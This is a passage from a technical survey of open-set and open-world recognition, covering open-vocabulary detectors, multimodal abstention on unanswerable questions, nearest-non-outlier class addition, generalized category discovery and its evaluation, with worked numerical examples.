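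Most of these detectors already have one negative query for background, often a vector of zeros. Its dot product with any region's embedding is 0, so background gets a logit of 0 and wins only if the logits for all the class names are negative. Adding 100 random words as negative queries raised OV-DETR's precision at 95% recall from 5.9% to 27.0%, but lowered its mean average precision on known objects from 43.0% to 40.1%. Other detectors got worse or lost too many known objects. With 100 random embeddings, Detic made no mistakes on absent classes, but it found only 371 objects correctly instead of 14,670.

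Unlike the classifiers, the detectors showed no clear link between ordinary performance and rejection. ViLD had the highest mean average precision on known objects but the lowest area under the precision-recall curve for rejection.

### Questions with no right option

A chat model that accepts images can write "that is a raccoon" even if nobody gave it the name. A multiple-choice question takes away this freedom, because the options act as a query set. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built a test of 2,095 questions with no valid option, from an existing benchmark called MMBench:

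- In 820 questions, they removed the correct option. A model might see a raccoon and have to choose between cat, dog and horse.
- In 919, they replaced all the options with ones from an unrelated question.
- In 356, they paired the question with an unrelated image.

Under their main measure, dual accuracy, a model earns credit only if it answers the original question correctly and declines the altered one, with the options in every rotated order. Naming the removed answer also counts as declining. The table shows results in per cent for questions with the correct option removed. "Ordinary" is accuracy on the original questions, and the last two columns show results with either a "none of the above" option or an instruction to use that answer if nothing fits.

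| Model | Ordinary | No hint | Extra option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7 | 32.2 | 49.0 | 58.5 |
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1 | 43.5 | 55.9 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 59.3 |

The models usually detected unrelated images more reliably than missing answers. Without a hint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.1% on unrelated images and 32.2% on missing answers. When the correct answer is missing, the remaining options are still plausible, which makes these questions similar to near-known unknowns.

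Across the 22 models, ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly (about 0.22) with accuracy on the altered questions that lacked the correct option. Miyai and colleagues found that some models failed because they misunderstood the image, and others because the language model didn't decline to answer. Step-by-step reasoning and self-checking helped the second group. A developer can't tell from the wrong answer alone which problem to fix.

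Newer models still answer many unanswerable questions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest false-answer rate of the tested models on every benchmark. On MedXpertQA-MM, the only benchmark in the comparison with images, it still answered 54% of the unanswerable medical questions. The Qwen models answered at least 90% of the unanswerable questions on every benchmark.

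Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, instead made questions unanswerable by hiding, damaging or contradicting the evidence. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 declined to answer 4.9% of the unanswerable university-level science questions, compared with 4.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A prompt that stressed the consequences of a wrong answer raised these figures to 37%, 18% and 42%, respectively.

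Adding a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer had a larger effect. Claude then declined 83% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 61% to 38%. This test is closer to classification with a reject option than to open-set recognition, because a blurred diagram isn't a new class. In both tasks, a model that declines too often loses accuracy on the inputs it should answer.

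### Adding refusals to a trained model

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counts the individual correct answers a model loses when abstention is added. Zhang first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ordinary questions, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on the logits for the first token of its reply to estimate whether the question is answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system replaces the reply with the "none of the above" option. The method, ReFrain, is essentially a postprocessor with a learned score.

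The test used questions built with Miyai and colleagues' method, of which 5,626 were answerable. The next table shows the share of unanswerable questions each system declined and how many previously correct answers it lost.

| System | Declined | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding refusals | 54.6% | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.9% | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed in calibration | 74.1% | 8 |
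| Same classifier, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 |
| Training the model itself to refuse | 87.5% | 140 |

Three of these rows use the same classifier, so the difference between 0 and 298 lost answers comes from the threshold alone. When no losses are allowed, Zhang also gives a guarantee for answerable questions, similar to that of conformal prediction. If a new group of questions about related images is exchangeable with the 183 calibration groups, the chance of losing any of its correct answers is at most 1 in 184.

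Training the model to refuse also corrected 33 of its earlier mistakes, which ReFrain can't do because it only replaces answers with refusals. On a separate set of science diagrams, the trained model lost four correct answers and gained five, and its refusal rate on unanswerable questions was 4.9 percentage points higher than that of ReFrain with the 0.5% allowance. ReFrain's advantage is therefore clearest for a developer who can't accept losing any existing correct answers.

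### People and objects that nobody has registered

A personalised assistant has to recognise a particular dog, cup or person. Its known classes are individuals, so a new dog can be unknown even if the model can identify its breed. Most such systems require users to register each individual. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) presents TAME-O, which is designed to detect new individuals during conversation and open a record for each.

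TAME-O stores descriptions and images from past conversations. When a dog appears, it compares the dog with each stored individual and gives recent memories more weight, because appearances change:

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = e^{-\lambda (t_{\max} - t_j)/N}$$

Here $s_j$ is the sum of the text and image similarities to memory $j$, $t_j$ is that memory's place in the sequence, and $N$ is the number of memories. Suppose a dog has two memories, the older with a similarity of 0.6 and the newer with 1.4. With $\lambda = 2$, the weights are 0.37 and 1, so the score is 1.18 instead of the unweighted average of 1.0. The system passes the highest-scoring individuals to the language model, which classifies the dog being identified as one of them or as new.

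If the assistant mistakes a new dog for one it has already recorded, it mixes up their histories. The opposite error, which Hong and colleagues call concept fission, splits one dog's history between two records. TAME-O periodically searches for similar records and merges those that the language model classifies as the same individual.

On a benchmark with 45 individuals and 450 conversation turns, TAME-O with Qwen3.5-9B identified the right individual, or correctly opened a new record, 71.5% of the time. A simpler version that used one similarity threshold was right 31.6% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the language model's comparison, since replacing only that step with a threshold lowered the result to 46.3%. Removing only the time weighting lowered it to 66.6%. Merging cut the final rate of concept fission from 22.0% to 13.8%.

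The 71.5% is a poor measure of how well the assistant detects strangers. Each individual is new only once, so about nine in ten decisions involve someone or something already in memory. An assistant could get every first meeting wrong and still score about 90%. The false positive rate on first meetings alone is the useful figure for a system that must not confuse a visitor with a family member.

### What "unknown" means without the training data

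Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a class was absent from CLIP's training data, because the company didn't release the images. Researchers can search the training data when it is a public collection of web images, but searching the captions would miss a raccoon in the background of a photograph whose caption mentions only a garden. This makes it hard to rule out the benchmark leakage described earlier.

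The query-set definition avoids this problem, since anyone can check whether a name is on a list. But it doesn't test whether a model can handle something it has never seen. Rejecting a raccoon because its name is missing may be easier if the model has learned what raccoons look like. Scheirer and colleagues' open-space risk also loses its meaning without the training data. A developer can still measure distance from the names or from a private set of labelled images, but this limits only the region around those references, not around everything the model has learned.

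To test a model on new classes, researchers could photograph products that first appeared after its training data ended. They would need a reliable cutoff date and would have to exclude products that were shown before it or that look almost the same as older ones. Results on these images would be comparable with earlier open-set tests, unlike results from deleting "raccoon" from the list of class names.

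## What to do with rejected inputs

A system that rejects raccoons will keep rejecting them until someone adds "raccoon" to its classes. In *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015), Bendale and Boult describe a loop for adding classes. The system collects the inputs it rejects as unknown, a person labels them, and the system adds the new classes without retraining from scratch. The loop then repeats with whatever the system still rejects. Bendale and Boult wanted to avoid full retraining because a deep network for 1,000 classes took five or six days to train at the time.

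### Adding a class by adding a mean

Their method, nearest non-outlier (NNO), represents each class by a single point:

1. Learn a linear transformation $W$ from an initial set of classes, so that images of the same class end up close together.
2. Average the features of each class's training images to get its mean $\mu_k$.
3. Score a new image for each class by its transformed distance from the mean. The score falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a set distance $r$:

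$$f_k(x) = C\left(1 - \frac{\lVert W^\top F(x) - W^\top \mu_k \rVert}{r}\right)$$

4. Return the class with the highest score, or reject the image if no score is above zero.
5. When a person has labelled images of a new class, average their features and add the result to the list of means. $W$ and $r$ stay the same.

The constant $C$ is 1 divided by the volume of a ball of radius $r$. Bendale and Boult state that this makes the score integrate to 1, like a probability density, but in $m$ dimensions it integrates to $1/(m+1)$. The mistake doesn't affect the decisions, because $C$ is the same for every class.

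Suppose there is one transformed feature, with the cat mean at 0, the dog mean at 10 and $r = 4$. A raccoon at 5 is too far from both means, so NNO rejects it. If a person then labels three raccoons at 4.8, 5.0 and 5.5, their mean is 5.1, and NNO correctly labels the next raccoon at 5. But a cat at 3, which NNO used to label correctly, is now closer to the raccoon mean than to the cat mean, so NNO labels it a raccoon.

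Thresholding the distance limits open-space risk in the transformed space, but Bendale and Boult acknowledge that risk in the original space can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions $W$ discards.

They tested NNO on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet's 2010 competition, with 500 classes available as known and 500 as unknown. In one experiment they learned $W$ from 50 classes and added 50 at a time, up to 200. In another they started with 200 and added 100 at a time, up to 500. The tests included up to 500 unknown classes, and the system's response to an unknown image counted as correct only if it rejected the image.

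Without unknown classes, NNO performed about as well as an ordinary nearest-class-mean classifier. With 500 known and 500 unknown classes, its accuracy was almost 74% higher. This comparison favors NNO because the ordinary classifier never rejects anything and so gets every unknown image wrong. NNO picks the same nearest mean and only adds a distance limit beyond which it rejects the image. A nearest-mean classifier with a threshold on its softmax probability would have been a more informative baseline.

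The 1-vs-set machine did slightly better than NNO with 50 known classes and worse with 200, and it can't add classes incrementally. Learning $W$ took 15 hours for 50 classes and 22 hours for 200, but adding a class required only computing an average.

### What ends up in the rejected pool

Bendale and Boult assumed perfect human labels at every step. Without such labels, rejection errors carry over into the new classes. Suppose a system receives 1,000 known and 200 unknown inputs, rejects 5% of the known ones and accepts 20% of the unknown ones. It then rejects 50 known and 160 unknown inputs, so 24% of the 210 rejected inputs belong to known classes. That share rises as unknown inputs become rarer.

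A person who labels the whole pool can identify the 50 known inputs, so the only loss is the time this takes. But the other 40 unknown inputs never reach the pool, because the system has assigned them to known classes. If they are raccoons, they are probably the ones that look most like cats. The new class would lack the examples that are most useful for separating raccoons from cats.

The damage is greater if the system treats the whole pool as one new class. Suppose the raccoons average 10 on some feature, the rejected cats average 4, and the pool as a whole averages 8.6. With $r = 3$, NNO would accept everything from 5.6 to 11.6 as a raccoon, when it should accept 7 to 13. Raccoons above 11.6 go back into the pool, where they may look like yet another new class. Bendale and Boult warn that errors would compound this way if the system's own outputs served as labels.

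### Discovering classes without labels

Labelling every rejected input is expensive, so researchers have tried to group unlabelled images into classes automatically. *Novel class discovery* assumes that every unlabelled image belongs to a new class. Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2019), in *Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering*, first train a network on labelled known classes, so that its features reflect the kinds of difference that separate classes. They then group the unlabelled images into $K$ clusters and refine the clusters and features together. If $z_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $\mu_k$ the centre of cluster $k$, the probability that the image belongs to the cluster is

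$$p(k \mid i) \propto \left(1 + \frac{\lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2}{\alpha}\right)^{-\frac{\alpha+1}{2}}$$

Training pushes these probabilities towards sharper targets, computed by squaring each probability and dividing by the size of its cluster. With $\alpha = 1$, an image at distances of 1 and 2 from two centres has probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. If the clusters are equally large, its targets are 0.86 and 0.14. This tightens the clusters, but it also reinforces the assignment of any image that started in the wrong one.

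On sets of 30 new ImageNet classes, this method grouped 78.3% of images correctly, compared with 71.9% for ordinary k-means clustering on the features from the labelled classes. But it isn't suited to the pool above, because a quarter of that pool belongs to known classes.

*Generalised category discovery* allows this mixture. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Category Discovery*, start with some labelled images of known classes and a larger unlabelled set containing both known and new classes. For birds, they had 1,500 labelled images of 100 species and 4,500 unlabelled images of 200 species. Their method works as follows:

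1. Fine-tune a vision transformer that learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. The training pulls together two distorted copies of the same image, as well as labelled images of the same class.
2. Place one cluster centre at the average of each known class's labelled images, and add further centres among the unlabelled images for the new classes.
3. Assign each unlabelled image to its nearest centre, while keeping every labelled image in the cluster of its class.
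4. Move each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeat from step 3 until the clusters stop changing.

An unlabelled image of a cat should join the cat cluster, and images of raccoons should form their own cluster. This clustering method therefore needs no rejection threshold, but it needs a whole collection of images at once. When new data arrive, a developer has to retrain the model from scratch.

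### How many new classes are there?

Both methods need the number of clusters, which nobody knows in advance. Vaze and colleagues cluster all the images with different numbers of clusters and choose the number that groups the labelled images most accurately, because too few clusters would merge known classes and too many would split them. The estimate was correct for the 100 classes of CIFAR100, but it was 231 for the 200 bird species and 520 for the 683 plant species of Herbarium 19, a collection of dried specimens.

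To estimate how many classes a set of unlabelled images contains, Han and colleagues hide the labels of some known classes and mix their images with the unlabelled ones. They find the number of clusters that best recovers the hidden classes, and the number that gives the most compact and best-separated clusters among the unlabelled images. They then cluster again using the average of the two numbers, and count the clusters that remain after discarding very small ones. For three sets of 30 ImageNet classes, the estimates were 34, 31 and 32. Using these estimates instead of the true number lowered clustering accuracy from 78.3% to 77.6%.

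Later methods estimate the number of classes in other ways. Zhao, Wen and Han (2023), in *Learning Semi-supervised Gaussian Mixture Models for Generalized Category Discovery*, split and merge clusters during training, according to how compact and well separated they are. *CiPR* (2023) builds a hierarchy of clusters and merges them one pair at a time.

### Matching clusters to classes

A cluster has no name, so measuring accuracy requires matching clusters to classes. Clustering accuracy uses the one-to-one matching $p$ that gives the most correct answers:

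$$\text{ACC} = \max_{p} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{y_i = p(\hat{y}_i)\}$$

Here $M$ is the number of unlabelled images, $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is its cluster. The counts in the next table come from *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 7 | 46 |
| Output 2 | 44 | 5 |

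Matching output 1 to class A and output 2 to class B gives 12 correct answers out of 102. The opposite matching gives 90, so the clustering accuracy is 88%. Using the better matching is fair if both classes are new, because the numbering of the outputs is arbitrary.

Now suppose class A is "cat", a known class, class B is "raccoon", and output 1 is the one the network learned to use for cats. The system has called 46 raccoons cats and put 44 cats in a new class. Only 12 answers are correct, but the usual measure still gives 88%, because it matches the "cat" output to raccoons.

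Wang and colleagues instead keep the names of the known classes fixed and match only the new outputs to the new classes. They compared seven systems under both rules. The two rules gave identical results on CIFAR10 and ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. On Herbarium 19, the highest accuracy on new classes fell from 41.1% to 18.5% under their rule. SimGCD with CLIP features, a classifier with outputs for both known and new classes, fell from 38.3% to 12.6% and from second place to last.

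### Results in 2025 and 2026

Most published results still use the usual matching, and researchers commonly assume they know the number of classes. The next table gives percentage accuracy on known and new classes from *When Recognition Meets Discovery* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026). All the methods use the same pretrained transformer.

| Method | ImageNet-100, known / new | Birds, known / new | Cars, known / new | Herbarium 19, known / new |
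|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues, 2022 | 89.8 / 66.3 | 56.6 / 48.7 | 57.6 / 29.9 | 51.0 / 27.0 |
| SimGCD | 93.1 / 77.9 | 65.6 / 57.7 | 71.9 / 45.0 | 58.0 / 36.4 |
| DebGCD, 2025 | 94.3 / 81.6 | 71.8 / 63.5 | 81.6 / 57.4 | 58.9 / 38.5 |
| DebGCD with Liu and colleagues' method | 94.1 / 81.7 | 72.8 / 63.8 | 81.6 / 57.8 | 59.2 / 39.0 |

Accuracy on new classes has improved a great deal since 2022, but even the best method in the table groups only about 58% of images of new car models correctly. ImageNet-100 is easier partly because the transformer was pretrained on images of the "new" classes, although without labels. Some methods do better on individual datasets. *Fourier Self-Supervision for Fine-Grained Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) lists an overall accuracy of 73.6% on birds for SelEx, a 2024 method, and *Identifying Latent Concepts and Structures for Generalized Category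 Discovery* (2026) reports 79.8% after adding a module to SelEx.

Liu and colleagues argue that recognising known classes and discovering new ones compete for the same features. In a trained SimGCD network, they separated the directions in which features vary most from the rest. On CIFAR100, using only the main directions raised accuracy on known classes by 2.9 points but lowered it on new ones by 24.7. Using only the other directions raised accuracy on new classes by 4.1 points. Training with labels seems to concentrate the features on differences between known classes, so a network trained on cats and dogs may discard information about a raccoon's ringed tail.

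The method applies the supervised loss to the main directions and the unsupervised loss to the rest. Adding this and two other components to SimGCD raised overall accuracy on birds from 60.3% to 66.1%. But swapping the two losses still gave 65.5% overall, with higher accuracy on new species (63.2% against 60.9%). Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on which loss is applied to which directions.

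### Finding new classes of objects

Learning from rejected inputs is harder for a detector, because it must first notice that there is an object to reject. ORE, the detector presented in *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021), creates its own training examples of unknown objects. Among the proposed boxes that don't overlap a labelled object, it labels those with the highest objectness scores "unknown". When people later supply labels for a new class, ORE learns that class and then trains again on a small stored set of examples from old and new classes.

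Suppose a photograph has a labelled horse and an unlabelled elephant. If the two remaining boxes with the highest objectness scores contain the elephant and a dark shadow, ORE learns to treat both as unknown objects. It can also miss a real object that gets a low objectness score because it looks unlike any labelled object in the training data. ORE also fits its rejection score on held-out data with labelled unknown objects, but a developer wouldn't have those labels for a truly new class.

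OW-DETR, a 2022 successor, uses a transformer and selects possible unknown objects by how strongly they activate the network's features. PROB (2023) estimates the probability that a box contains an object of any kind, instead of labelling boxes as unknown during training. *Generalized Category Discovery in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) extends discovery to individual pixels, which the system must assign to known or new classes.

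### Letting a person label a chosen few

Active learning reduces the cost of labelling by choosing which images a person should label. A common rule picks the images with the most uncertain predictions, because their labels should help most. If the unlabelled images include unknown classes, much of the labelling budget can go to them. Lyu and Beksi found that the rule could do worse than random selection.

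*Open-set active learning* tries to spend the labels on known classes only. Lyu and Beksi use two networks in turn. One filters out images with high energy, which they compute from the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

An image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has an energy of −4.1, while one with logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 has an energy of −1.7 and is more likely to belong to an unknown class. The other network ranks the remaining images by a combination of uncertainty and energy, and a person labels the highest-ranked ones.

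In Lyu and Beksi's hardest CIFAR10 test, only two of the ten classes were known, and a person labelled 1,500 images in each of ten rounds. With random selection, about 1,200 of the images labelled in the first round would belong to unknown classes. Lyu and Beksi's method had the highest accuracy in all their comparisons. In a test on CIFAR100, the method did worse than random selection without its filter, but still worked well when it kept the filter and ranked images by uncertainty alone.

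In each round, the filter treats the 5% of unlabelled images with the highest energy as unknown and learns to raise their energy further. An unusual cat among them may therefore become harder to recover in later rounds. The method also discards the raccoons, whereas open-world recognition would add them as a new class. A developer who wants to add a raccoon class should instead send a few images from each cluster of rejected inputs to a person, who can name the cluster or recognise that it contains unusual cats.

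### Keeping the old classes

Training a network only on images of a new class can make it forget the old ones. Every raccoon image raises the "raccoon" logit and lowers the "cat" logit, and there are no cat images to reverse the change. If a cat had logits of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "raccoon", raising the constant for "raccoon" by 3 would change its label, even with the same features. Changes to the features can do more damage, because all the old classes depend on them.

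ORE's stored examples counteract this, but they take up memory and may not represent the full variety of an old class. NNO keeps the features fixed, so the old means remain valid. Its accuracy on known classes still fell as Bendale and Boult added more classes, partly because adding a mean can cause NNO to assign inputs from an old class, like the cat at 3, to the new one. Fixed features may also separate new classes poorly. NNO performed better when it learned its transformation from 200 classes than from 50.

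Retraining on all the old and new data, as the method of Vaze and colleagues requires, lets every class influence the features but needs the old images and more computation. In class-incremental discovery, a model first learns the known classes and later receives only unlabelled images. Wang and colleagues note that tests of this task also measure how well the model still recognises the old classes. Accuracy on the new classes alone would not show a drop in accuracy on the old ones.

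### One class or two?

Even perfect features don't determine what should count as a class. Han and colleagues point out that the same objects could form groups by colour, size or shape. Vaze and colleagues give the example of car photographs, which people could label by manufacturer, model or variant. They regard the level of detail as set by the labels, not by the images.

Suppose the rejected pool contains 30 photographs each of two breeds of goat. The developer probably wants one new class, "goat", if the known classes are cat, dog and horse, but two if the known classes are breeds of sheep. A system that separates the two breeds perfectly would have a clustering accuracy of 100% if the test labels distinguish the breeds, but only 50% if they don't, because only one cluster can be matched to "goat".

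The methods for estimating the number of classes take their level of detail from the known classes, so they work best when the new classes are equally specific. If the known classes include both "horse" and individual dog breeds, it is unclear whether the two goat clusters should be one class or two. Someone who knows what the labels are for has to decide.
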